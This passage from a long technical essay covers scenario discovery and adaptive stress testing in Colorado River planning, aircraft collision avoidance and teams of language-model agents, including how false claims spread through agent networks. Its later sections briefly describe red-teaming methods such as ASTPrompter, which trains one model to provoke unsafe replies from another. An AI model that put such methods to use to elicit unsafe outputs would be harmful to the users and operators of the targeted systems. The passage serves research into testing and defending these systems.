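The density of a box depends on which futures the analyst chose to simulate. Suppose the box of 120 runs in the PRIM example covers rainfall drops of 10% to 20%, and 20% was the largest drop simulated. Extending the range to 30% would add about 120 runs to the box. If the plan fails in all of them, the density rises from 62.5% to 81% with no change in the plan or the climate.

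The Colorado analysts drew flow sequences from four sources, which could supply different numbers of them. Almost two-thirds of the sequences came from the long reconstructions and only 6% from climate models, so the analysts repeated sequences until all four sources had equal weight. By 2060, a Lee Ferry deficit occurred in about 1% of the futures from measured or reconstructed flows, in 2% to 8% of those that combined the two, and in 17% to 25% of those from climate models. Using the midpoints of these ranges, the overall deficit rate is about 7% with equal weights and about 3% if each sequence is counted once.

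Nobody knows how much weight climate models deserve, so neither figure is more correct than the other. But when the Bureau of Reclamation repeated the search with other weights, the limits of the boxes changed only modestly. In the first worked example, the most plausible failure also changed much less than its probability did when the assumptions changed. Planners can therefore rely more on the flow at which deliveries fail than on the share of futures in which they fail.

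Boxes also fit slanted regions badly. Suppose two inputs each vary evenly between 0 and 1, and the plan fails when their sum is at least 1.5. The failing region is a triangle in one corner of a square. A box in which both inputs exceed 0.75 contains only failures but misses half of them. A box in which both exceed 0.5 contains every failure, but half its runs are safe. The best compromise, with both limits at about 0.65, has coverage and density of about 83%. The problem grows with the number of inputs. When three inputs add up in the same way, the best compromise reaches about 73% on both measures, and with five inputs only 56%.

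Analysts can address this problem by rotating the axes before the search. In the example with two inputs, a single limit on their sum would describe the failures perfectly. Analysts can find such combinations with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which data vary most, and then run PRIM on the new axes. However, a combination may be hard to interpret. A water manager can make sense of "total demand from cities and farms" but not of "0.8 times rainfall minus 0.6 times the interest rate".

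PRIM can also find patterns that are due to chance. If a model has dozens of inputs and only 100 runs fail, one input may happen to be high in most of those runs without having caused any of the failures. To check for this, analysts repeat the search on many random subsets of the runs and count how often each limit reappears. If a limit on rainfall appears in 95 of 100 repetitions and a limit on interest rates in 20, they would keep the rainfall limit and probably drop the other.

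None of these remedies helps with an error that every run shares. The Colorado model assigns the demand along small tributaries in the Upper Basin to the larger rivers they feed. Farms on a tributary can run dry late in summer while the main river still has water, so the model greatly underestimates shortages there. It also overestimates the benefit of conservation, because water saved in a city on the main river doesn't help a farm upstream on a tributary. The analysts knew of this flaw and warned readers about it, but they may have missed others. Building several models, as Bankes recommended, improves the chances of noticing such flaws.

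### The rules after 2026

The 2012 study identified the operating rules after 2026 as one of the main influences on Lake Mead, and the states have since had to negotiate them. The Bureau kept using the method, and Coyote Gulch (2025), a blog, described how the Bureau's modelling team in Boulder, Colorado, brought such tests into the negotiations so that water managers could see how and why their ideas might fail. In related research, the University of Colorado's *Colorado River Basin Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* project used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves candidate solutions over many generations, to create thousands of operating policies for Lake Mead, then tested them in a range of futures.

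An earlier application to Lake Powell shows why the conditions for failure can be more useful than a count of failures. *Looking Beyond Risk* (Prairie, 2021) examined 332 sequences of flow and found that the lake fell too low to generate electricity by 2026 in 30 of them (9%). It also found that failure was likely if flows from 2021 to 2026 averaged 11.4 maf a year or less. The average for 2017 to 2021 had been 11.5 maf, so the lake would be close to failure if the recent drought merely continued. The 9% figure does not show this because most of the sequences were wetter than the recent drought.

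The government's draft environmental impact statement for the new rules, published in January 2026, tests each alternative with 400 flow sequences. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), an appendix to the statement, analysts took 200 sequences from three existing sets, then added 200 more, each as different as possible from those already chosen. They measured the difference with the Mahalanobis distance, comparing features such as the driest five years and the wettest ten. Before the last step, they discarded 996 candidates as implausibly wet. The aim, Zeff (2024) explains in a presentation on the models, was to cover a wide range of conditions without assigning likelihoods beforehand.

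In at least half of the 400 sequences, the driest periods of two to twenty years are drier than any on record. Readers of an impact statement still want to know how likely a failure is, so the Bureau of Reclamation includes one set of sequences as a reference in every analysis of failure conditions. In this set, the river continues to dry and its flow becomes more variable. The reference is meant to help readers judge how likely bad outcomes are if the current decline continues.

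Measured flows allow a rough check on the conditions found in 2012. The river's natural flow averaged 14.6 maf a year from 1906 to 2024, but only 13.0 maf from 1988 to 2024 and 12.4 maf from 2000 to 2024. If the pattern since 2000 continued until 2060, it would meet both conditions for a failure at Lake Mead. The average would be below 15 maf, and at least one run of eight consecutive years would average below 13 maf, as must happen in any 25 years that average 12.4 maf. It would also meet one of the two conditions for a Lee Ferry deficit, an average below 13.8 maf. The dry conditions that the study associated with failure therefore seem more plausible than the measured record suggested in 2012, although 25 years of flow are too few to establish the average over half a century.

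Despite this analysis, the seven states had not reached a long-term consensus even after more than four years of input from them and others, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Description of Alternatives* (2026), part of the final impact statement of July 2026. Scenario discovery can show the parties when each proposal fails and whom the failure would hurt, but it cannot settle who should give up water. The states would have opposing interests even if every failure were mapped, because the Lee Ferry threshold protects the Lower Basin's supply and exposes the Upper Basin to demands for cuts, while measures to protect Lake Mead mostly require cuts in the Lower Basin.

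### Do people decide better with scenarios?

Nobody can rerun the negotiations without the scenarios to find out whether the states would have done worse, so evidence has to come from experiments, and there are few. Phadnis (2017) reviewed the literature on scenario planning in general and found only three earlier experiments on whether it affects managers' judgement, all with students. Two tested whether scenarios change people's confidence and had opposite results. In the third, scenarios made participants less sensitive to how a problem was worded, and participants rated their own decisions as better.

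In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments on how users respond to different descriptions of the futures in which a policy fails, including boxes on rotated axes. Users preferred the rotated versions because they were more accurate and simpler, but mainly when the inputs they combined were similar in kind. This supports rotating the axes to describe slanted regions, within limits. An analyst can safely combine two sources of demand, but should hesitate to combine rainfall with interest rates.

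Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts about scenarios produced by scenario discovery and ones people had written in the traditional way. The experts found the traditional scenarios easier to understand and most useful early on, when a group is still defining its problem. They thought the computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for comparing options.

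Gong, Lempert and colleagues compared scenarios with forecasts in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017). Participants used a computer tool to explore a large set of strategies for managing a fishery, some of which adapted to new information. They had to recommend one that would serve several goals, although much about the future was uncertain. One version of the tool presented the uncertainty as alternative scenarios, and the other as a forecast with best-estimate probabilities, according to Columbia University's description of the project.

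The task was designed to be difficult. Only 25% of the strategies came close to the best available compromises between the goals, and only 5% also held up in the worst cases, making them robust. Lempert reports that participants who saw scenarios paid more attention to bad outcomes and chose robust strategies more often than those who saw forecasts.

RAND's method is supposed to have this effect, but whether it improves decisions depends on how accurate the forecast is. A strategy that survives the worst case often does less well in the expected one. If the best-estimate probabilities are accurate, a participant can reasonably accept a small risk of a bad outcome for a better average result. Focusing on the worst cases helps most when the probabilities are unreliable. Because the fishery was hypothetical, no real outcome could show whether its probabilities were reliable.

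Parker and colleagues measured which descriptions people prefer, but the descriptions people prefer may not help them choose better plans. Neither experiment followed a real decision to its outcome or tested groups with opposing interests that must agree on a plan, such as the Colorado River states. Lempert, who helped develop robust decision making, co-authored both studies, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence.

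## Searching for collisions in an aircraft warning system

The Colorado analysts fixed each sequence of river flows before running their model. When two aircraft meet, the pilots and the onboard warning systems respond to each other every second, so a small change in one pilot's course can alter every later instruction. Adaptive stress testing is a search method for such systems. A program chooses disturbances one step at a time and uses the results of earlier runs to steer later ones towards failure, whereas the bank-network studies looked for a single worst shock.

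The method's best-documented use is on ACAS X, the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) that airliners carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, instruct the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The systems on different aircraft exchange messages so that they don't send two pilots the same way. RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in 2018, but airlines have been slow to adopt it. In June 2026 the trade publication AIN (2026) still listed a version of TCAS as the latest standard for installed systems.

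### Choosing disturbances second by second

In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still developing it. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Each simulated encounter lasts up to 50 steps of one second. For encounters between two aircraft, the starting positions and speeds come from a statistical model based on radar data from across American airspace, and they stay fixed throughout a search. In these experiments, the disturbances x were only the pilots' own actions, such as turning, climbing or changing speed. x can include any other random factor, such as wind, sensor errors or slow pilots, but here the sensors were perfect and the pilots always obeyed instructions, five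 seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one.

After each step the program receives a reward R:

R = log p(x | s) if the encounter continues,

R = R_E if it ends in a near collision,

R = −d if it ends without one.

Here p(x | s) is the probability density of the disturbance x when the simulation is in state s, d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest approach, and R_E is a fixed bonus. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in a near collision, the most likely one has the highest total. The distance d helps the program search before it has found any failure, because a miss by 300 feet scores better than a miss by 3,000 feet.

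One near collision that Lee and colleagues found had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, or a log-likelihood of about −40. If R_E is zero and d is in feet, its score is also about −40. A far more ordinary run, with a log-likelihood of −10 and a miss of 300 feet, would score −310. The scoring therefore puts finding a failure ahead of finding a likely one.

The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software without access to its internal state, so the search program could not save an encounter halfway through and try several continuations. Lee and colleagues instead had the search program choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the program can return to any moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

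To choose between seeds, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences tried so far. At a moment it has reached N times, it selects the seed with the highest value of

Q + c√(log N / n),

where Q is the average reward that followed the seed, n is the number of times the program has tried it, and c is a constant, set to 100 here. Suppose one seed has averaged −150 over 50 tries and another −180 over two. Their values are about −122 and −39, so the program tries the second seed again, because two tries are too few to dismiss it. From time to time it also adds a new seed. Once a run leaves the known part of the tree, the program picks the remaining seeds at random.

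### Near collisions in the simulator

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, and found a near collision in 18. For the other 82, the method cannot show whether a near collision was impossible from the starting positions or the program missed one.

Many of the failures depended on timing. In one, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot was then below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. ACAS X later reversed the instruction, but the second response delay left too little time. In other failures, an aircraft turned unusually fast, climbed or dived suddenly towards the other, or moved against its instruction until the pilot responded.

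Lee and colleagues thought some of these encounters were even rarer than their model implied. The simulator leaves out the traffic alerts that real systems give pilots well before the first instruction, and pilots do not normally dive for five seconds after being told to climb. A search that rewards likelihood will tend to find such cases, because it favours failures whose likelihood the model overstates.

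The model also leaves out pilots who don't follow the system's instructions, which is a common problem. According to FAA figures reported by The Air Current, an aviation publication, only 65% of pilots comply with instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend. A search that included noncompliant pilots would probably find simpler and more likely near collisions than these.

The search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters in which three aircraft converged on one point. In some of these near collisions, all three aircraft received the same climb rate, so they drew closer horizontally without gaining any vertical separation. This happened because the systems coordinate in pairs. Usually at most one aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, and it stays level while they fly around it. In these encounters, all three received conflicting messages. The developers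 of ACAS X already knew of the problem, but the search found it without any information about how the coordination worked. Rediscovering a known problem in this way is better evidence for the method than a list of strange manoeuvres.

Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with random simulation, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more near collisions the longer it ran, while random simulation found none.

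### Encounters that only one system survives

A new system can be safer overall and still fail where the old one succeeded. To find such encounters, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators in parallel, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and fed both the same seeds. The pilots behave identically in both until the systems give different instructions. The reward favours a near collision in the first simulator and penalises one in the second. If ACAS X fails and TCAS does not, the total is

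R_E + d₂ + the log-likelihoods of both runs,

where d₂ is the distance by which the aircraft miss each other under TCAS.

If distances are in feet, the term d₂ makes ten more feet of clearance under TCAS outweigh a 22,000-fold drop in the joint likelihood of the two runs. The paired search therefore may not return the most likely encounter in which the two systems' outcomes differ, whereas the single search is designed to return the most likely collision.

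The search exposed a trade-off. ACAS X alerts pilots later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to react when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS instructed both pilots early enough to keep them apart, but ACAS X did not. In another, TCAS gave no instruction and the aircraft passed safely. ACAS X told both pilots to level off, but they were moving too fast to do so before they crossed in altitude. It then strengthened the same instructions, which brought the aircraft back together.

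Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters in which only TCAS failed. In one of these, TCAS issued its first instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so obeying them brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed the instructions, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots could respond, and following the new instructions led to a third crossing and a near collision.

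A designer could prevent some of the ACAS X failures by making the system alert earlier, but this would cause more unnecessary alerts on ordinary flights. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the dangerous encounters happen, which the search does not measure.

### From a likely path to a failure rate

The failure rate is the total probability of all the paths that end in failure, but the search returns only one or a few of them. Suppose system A has one failing path with a probability of one in a million, and system B has 10,000 failing paths, each with a probability of one in ten million. B fails a thousand times as often as A, even though A's most likely failure is ten times as likely as B's. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) therefore treats finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure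 as separate tasks.

The share of encounters in which a search finds a near collision does not measure how often the system fails, either. Lee and colleagues found near collisions in 18% of their two-aircraft encounters, but they used 2,000 guided runs to search each one. When Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated a later version of ACAS X in about six million encounters, the near-collision rate was 0.017%, roughly a thousand times lower.

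We also cannot read the density of a single path as a probability. It leaves out how likely the starting positions are, and densities of paths with different numbers of steps are not comparable. One near collision from the paired search had a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. That is higher than the total failure rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ (0.017%) in the six million simulated encounters, even though Lee and colleagues considered encounters of this type very rare.

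The next table compares the results of the two paired searches with the rates from Lincoln Laboratory's simulations. Each search covered 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best runs from each position.

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions that the other system avoided | 39 | 28 | 1.4 |
| Starting positions that led to them | 22 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Rate in 6 million simulated encounters | 0.022% | 0.017% | 1.2 |
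| Rate in 75 million encounters from a second set | 0.044% | 0.036% | 1.2 |
| Rate in 100,000 encounters from a third set | 4.1% | 1.9% | 2.2 |

ACAS X does better in every row, but the searches don't reliably measure how much safer it is, because their counts depend on how many runs the analysts keep for each starting position. The rates also vary widely, because each set contains different encounters, but each rate estimates how often a system fails in a stated population. The case for certifying ACAS X used both the searches and rates of this kind.

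The obvious way to estimate a failure rate is to run random simulations and count the failures. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) states that the number of runs must exceed (1 − μ)/(με²), where μ is the true rate and ε is the acceptable relative error. With an acceptable error of 10%, estimating a rate of 0.017% takes about 570,000 runs, and estimating a rate of one in a billion takes 100 billion.

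Importance sampling reduces this number by making failures more common in the simulator and then correcting the estimate for the change. Suppose a certain manoeuvre always causes a collision and pilots make it once in 1,000 encounters. If the simulator makes it happen in half of all runs, each collision counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a collision. About 500 collisions in 1,000 runs then give an estimate of 500 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.1%, the correct rate. Random simulation would produce about one collision in the same number of runs.

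The correction works only if the altered simulator still produces every important kind of failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tested several methods on a pendulum that can fall to the left or to the right. One older method sampled falls in only one direction, and its estimates were on average 54% too low. The paper's own method, which makes the disturbance depend on the system's current state, sampled falls in both directions, and its estimates were 4% too low.

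They also tested a simple aircraft collision-avoidance system, which failed in 0.0022% of encounters in ten million random simulations. With 50,000 runs per estimate, their method's estimates of the failure rate were off by 18% on average, compared with 54% for random simulation. The method that Corso and colleagues had proposed two years earlier gave estimates 91% too low, so a sophisticated estimator can make a system look far safer than it is.

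Even a perfect estimator will give the wrong collision rate if the disturbance model is wrong. If a third of pilots ignore their instructions but the simulator assumes that all of them obey, more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. The searches also depend on the disturbance model, but a designer can replay a failure that a search has found and judge whether real pilots would fly that way.

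### Language models under the same search

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive stress test in 2025 or 2026 that steers several language-model agents through a sequence of events. In the nearest study, *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (2025), Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues used language models as drivers on a simulated motorway. They froze the traffic at one moment and used a tree search to change what the model received, for example by removing other cars' speeds, adding sensor noise or reordering the details. Each prompt had 240 possible versions. The search earned a reward when a change made the model's choices more erratic or more dangerous.

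Chakraborty and colleagues asked each model five times for its next action under each version. Across 20 traffic situations, a small Llama model gave more than two different answers in about 60% of versions, and a somewhat larger Qwen model did so in 24%. Both are far weaker than current models, so the comparison of methods is of more lasting interest. Searches limited to about 60 of the 240 versions found erratic behaviour in nearly the same share of cases as searches of the whole set. A random sample of 60 versions would on average have given the same share as the whole set, so by this measure the search did little to focus on versions that cause erratic behaviour, although Chakraborty and colleagues took the result as a sign of efficiency.

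The study also leaves out two features of the aircraft tests. Its reward does not include how likely a failure is, so the failure of a reliable sensor counts the same as that of an unreliable one. Time does not advance during a search, so other drivers cannot react to what the model does. Chakraborty and colleagues list controlling other agents over several steps as future work.

*ASTPrompter* (2024) trains one language model to write text that provokes another into unsafe replies. It keeps likelihood in the reward by favoring wording that is likely to occur in ordinary use, but it tests conversation rather than agents that carry out tasks.

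Other recent search methods resemble adaptive stress testing but do not look for the most likely path to failure. *ProbeAgent* (2026) generates executable tests for agents and groups the failures by cause. *CART* (2026) adapts its prompts to each model's earlier replies and usually provokes more failures than replaying fixed prompts does. It also reports what share of its tests went to each type of weakness, with the warning that these shares do not estimate how common the weaknesses are in real use.

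## Error cascades in teams of language-model agents

The language-model studies in the previous section tested one model at a time. But developers increasingly divide a job among several agents, with one planning the work, others researching or writing code, and another reviewing the result. Each agent reads what the others have written and can base its own work on their mistakes.

### How a false statement becomes a premise

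Suppose a team of agents has to report on a company's sales. The first agent mistakenly records the euro figures as dollars. The second adds them up and compares the total with a rival's dollar sales. The third concludes that the company has fallen behind. The reviewer checks this conclusion against the earlier notes and finds that everything agrees. Only the first agent misread the data, but the reviewer can't catch the error by comparing the conclusion with notes that already contain it.

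*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three mechanisms behind error cascades: agents treat each other's output as premises, repetition makes a claim look better supported, and agents store unchecked claims and reuse them. For example, if three documents report sales in dollars, a fourth agent sees three sources, even though all three trace back to a single source.

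Agents often fail to correct errors even when the right information is available. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents often kept their old answer after receiving corrections or new evidence during a discussion. Enlarging the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Teams whose agents all ran on the same model had fewer communication problems but recovered from errors less often. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also lists a shared model as a risk factor for cascades, because agents with the same blind spots are less able to correct each other.

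### The spreading equation

To measure how far a claim spreads, researchers need a rule for when an agent has adopted it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count a claim as adopted if the agent's output states it or would no longer hold without it. The second agent in the sales example counts as having adopted the claim even if it never mentions dollars, because its comparison depends on them.

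Their model follows a single false claim. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. One round later,

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − Πⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))].

The first part covers agents that already hold the claim. In each round, each of them drops it with probability δ, because it forgets the claim, corrects itself or checks the claim against an outside source. The second part covers new adopters. The entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if not, and β is the probability that reading one adopter convinces an agent. The product is the chance that no other agent convinces agent i, so 1 minus the product is the chance that at least one does. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads one adopter has a 37% chance of accepting the claim, and an agent that reads three has a chance of 1 − 0.63³ = 75%.

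Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to teams of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each network shape. The fitted β was 0.92 in a chain, 0.67 in a star with one central agent, and 0.37 in a network where every agent read all the others. The fitted δ never exceeded 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped what they had adopted. The curves match the data closely, but two free parameters can easily fit so few points. The trials tracked a meaningless codeword, which counted as adopted when an agent repeated it exactly. Agents have no reason to doubt a codeword, so these values describe copying and may overstate how readily agents believe false claims.

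When few agents hold the claim, the equation is nearly linear, and the number of adopters grows if βρ(A) > δ. Here ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A, the table of entries aᵢⱼ, and it plays the same role as λ in the bank networks. If five agents all read each other, ρ(A) is 4 and βρ(A) is 1.48, far above δ.

This threshold predicts short runs poorly, and Xie and colleagues' results show it failing in both directions. In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero because nothing an agent writes comes back to it. By the threshold, an error in a chain should not grow, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. When a filter checked claims before passing them on, one star-shaped team remained above the threshold, but only 18% of its agents ended up with the error, compared with 80% without the filter. An eigenvalue describes growth around loops over many rounds, but a chain has no loops, and a team may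 finish its task before slow growth matters. Xie and colleagues call the indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. For a real team, it is safer to run the full equation for the number of rounds the task takes.

Loops also need care when the links between agents are weak. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how strongly one agent's preferences in judging other agents' answers influence another agent's preferences. For a loop of three agents, it reports link strengths of only 0.12 to 0.19 but a growth factor above 1. The links alone cannot produce that growth factor, since each agent receives at most 2 × 0.19 = 0.38 from the other two. The rest probably reflects how firmly each agent keeps its own earlier preference, which corresponds to a low δ in the spreading equation.

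### Six frameworks and the role of the centre

Xie and colleagues then traced a more realistic error, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source, through six common software frameworks for building agent teams.

| Framework | Agents | Network shape | Average final share of adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 4 | Chain | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | 4 | Chain | 100% |
| LangGraph | 4 | Star | 100% |
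| CrewAI | 4 | Star | 100% |
| AutoGen | 3 | Shared conversation | 100% |
| CAMEL | 3 | Shared conversation | 100% |

In five of the six, every agent adopted the error in every run, even though the teams included reviewers. In the chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In the stars, the share of agents that had adopted it jumped as soon as the central agent passed it to its workers. In the shared conversations, it reached every agent within three steps.

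In a star network, how far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. When the central agent held the false claim, it spread to the whole team in both CrewAI and LangGraph. When an ordinary worker held it, the average share of infected agents was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because the central agent has to accept a worker's claim before it can reach anyone else. A developer who can add only one fact-check should therefore put it at the central agent.

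Xie and colleagues also argue that errors do more damage when they are corrected late. A correction at the second step came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work on average, and one at the sixth step after 3.9. But this measure counts the faulty work done before the correction, so it rises with delay almost by definition. It does not measure whether agents resisted the correction.

### Errors that shrink along the chain

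Other experiments found that errors shrink as agents pass on their work. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, which produced 1,250 responses on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers and wrote an improved version. The researchers split every response into single claims and scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), partly by comparing it with reference facts and partly by using a language model as a judge.

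In the three-agent chains, the average error score was 0.42 for the first agent and 0.27 for the third. The tables imply a score of about 0.35 for the second, so the score fell by a similar amount at each handover. In handovers, the receiving agent corrected 35.2% of the false claims, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse.

Some of the improvement came from making fewer claims. Later agents deleted 11.4% of the claims and spoiled or needlessly removed another 3.8% that had been correct. The error score improved even though factual accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

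The design also makes it hard to attribute the whole reduction to the chain. The averages for each model match the averages for each position exactly, which implies that GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The final score could be low just because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims. A further experiment varied the order, which allows a fairer comparison. GPT-5.3 did better when it had earlier answers to work from, scoring 0.33 or 0.34 in last place compared with 0.42 in first. When LLaMA came last, the score was 0.26 or 0.27, so the choice of the last model accounts for nearly as much of the reduction as the chain does.

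The two studies probably disagree because they used different kinds of claims. A model can recognise a mistake about photosynthesis because its training data covered the subject, but to find out where a particular company keeps its data, it has to rely on other agents or look the answer up. If that explanation is right, developers should worry most about claims specific to the task, and an acceptance rate measured on general knowledge would be too optimistic for those claims.

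### Predicting susceptibility from local measurements

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), a model to help developers identify the most vulnerable workflows without testing every one from end to end. They run the same task twice, once normally and once with an error in the information the agents receive. A separate language model then compares the two runs at every agent and scores the differences from 0 to 1 in four categories: factual errors, unsupported statements, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.

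REPA fits two tables of coefficients for each agent. One describes how errors in the source and in other agents' messages change what the agent receives, and the other describes how those changes alter what it writes. REPA then combines the tables along the workflow. Suppose there is a single category, a false source changes the first agent's input by 0.5, and the agent passes on 80% of the change. Its output changes by 0.4. If 90% of that reaches the second agent, which passes on half, the final answer changes by 0.18. Where several paths lead to the final answer, REPA adds their contributions. Because it sums over the paths that a run takes, it also works for chains without loops.

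Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models and six workflows, including a chain, a debate, a vote and a hierarchy. They calculated the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured changes in the final answers, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. REPA averaged 0.84. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial error without modeling the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

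The sizes of the changes were much harder to predict. REPA's average error was 0.22 to 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 to 0.26 of direct regression. Its rank correlation averaged 0.81 across ten subject areas, but good rankings often came with poor estimates of size. The correlation was 0.93 for questions about DNA and 0.82 for photosynthesis, while the average errors were 0.02 and 0.39. Yu and colleagues state that the scores measure responses to inserted errors, not the probability that a task will fail. REPA's success is therefore semi-quantitative and limited to ranking conditions within one benchmark.

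Even the ranking needs to be confirmed with other models and workflows, because the three models come from one family and the workflows were fixed in advance. The language model that scored the differences also received information about the intended error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. Yu and colleagues later checked a stricter scoring method against other models, but they note that this check does not validate the older scores on which the predictions are based.

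Errors that many agents receive at once are also worth examining closely. In the experiments, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents that read the shared input received the same false information, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent did.

### A reverse stress test of a six-agent team

In a simple example, a central agent passes a false claim to five workers, each of which accepts it with probability q. Two workers who reject the claim can usually stop it in a later vote or review, so failure means that at least four accept it. The developer tolerates failure in at most 10% of the cases where the central agent passes on a false claim. A reverse stress test finds the value of q above which the failure rate exceeds that limit.

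If the workers decide independently, the chance of failure is

5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵,

where the first term covers exactly four acceptances and the second covers five. At q = 0.2 the chance is only 0.7%, and it reaches 10% at q ≈ 0.42. The team can tolerate quite gullible workers because four of them have to make the same mistake.

Now suppose that all five workers run on the same model and always respond alike. The chance of failure is then q, so it reaches 10% at q = 0.10. The tipping value has fallen by three-quarters, even though no single worker has become more likely to accept an error.

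Real copies of a model fall somewhere between these extremes. A simple way to represent this, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies to teams that vote, is to assume that the workers respond alike in a share c of cases and independently in the rest. The chance of failure is then

cq + (1 − c)[5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵].

With c = 0.5, it reaches 10% at q ≈ 0.19. Even partial sharing removes most of the protection, because in the shared cases a single mistake is enough to cause a failure.

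The effect of sharing depends on the failure threshold. The next table gives the value of q at which the chance of failure reaches 10%.

| Failure means that the claim convinces | Independent workers | Alike half the time | Always alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one worker | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| At least three workers | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| At least four workers | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| All five workers | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

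Sharing a model makes a team safer when one worker's mistake is enough to cause harm, for instance by deleting a database. Five independent workers are more likely to include at least one that makes the mistake than five identical workers, which either all make it or all avoid it. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*. Shared errors help where one error does all the damage and hurt where a team relies on its members to make up for each other's errors.

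They also measured how often copies of current models make errors together. Three copies of a model had to work out a teammate's hidden habits, such as the convention it followed in a card game. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, and all three copies were wrong together 16% of the time, compared with 3.4% if their errors had been independent. Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time, and all three copies were wrong together 9% of the time, compared with 0.15% if their errors had been independent.

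In the formula above, these figures correspond to c ≈ 0.44 for GPT-5.4-mini and c ≈ 0.8 for Claude Opus 5.5. If the models shared their responses to false claims to the same degree, the tipping value for four of five workers would be about 0.22 for the first model and 0.12 for the second. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but more of them may occur in several workers at once. Developers therefore cannot assume that more accurate models will make the tipping value for independent workers safe to use. However, misreading a teammate is a different task from accepting a false claim, so c would have to be measured again.

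### Mapping failure over three uncertainties

Scenario discovery can extend the search from one tipping value to a map over q, c and the shape of the network. For example, the same five workers can be connected in three ways. In a star, the central agent tells all five the claim. In a chain, it tells only the first worker, and each worker that accepts the claim tells the next. In a star with discussion, each worker that rejected the claim then hears it once from every worker that accepted it, and accepts it with probability q each time.

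| Network shape | Independent workers | Alike half the time | Always alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Star | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Star with discussion | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

One round of discussion cuts the tipping value by more than half when workers are independent, but the shape makes no difference when workers always respond alike.

Suppose an analyst draws q evenly between 0 and 0.5 and c evenly between 0 and 1, divides the runs equally among the three shapes, and marks a run as a failure if the chance that at least four workers accept is 10% or more. About 59% of the runs fail. PRIM, the box-finding method from the Colorado River study, could describe the failures with the single limit q ≥ 0.2, with 87% coverage and 85% density. Adding the limit c ≥ 0.5 raises the density to 100% but lowers the coverage to 51%.

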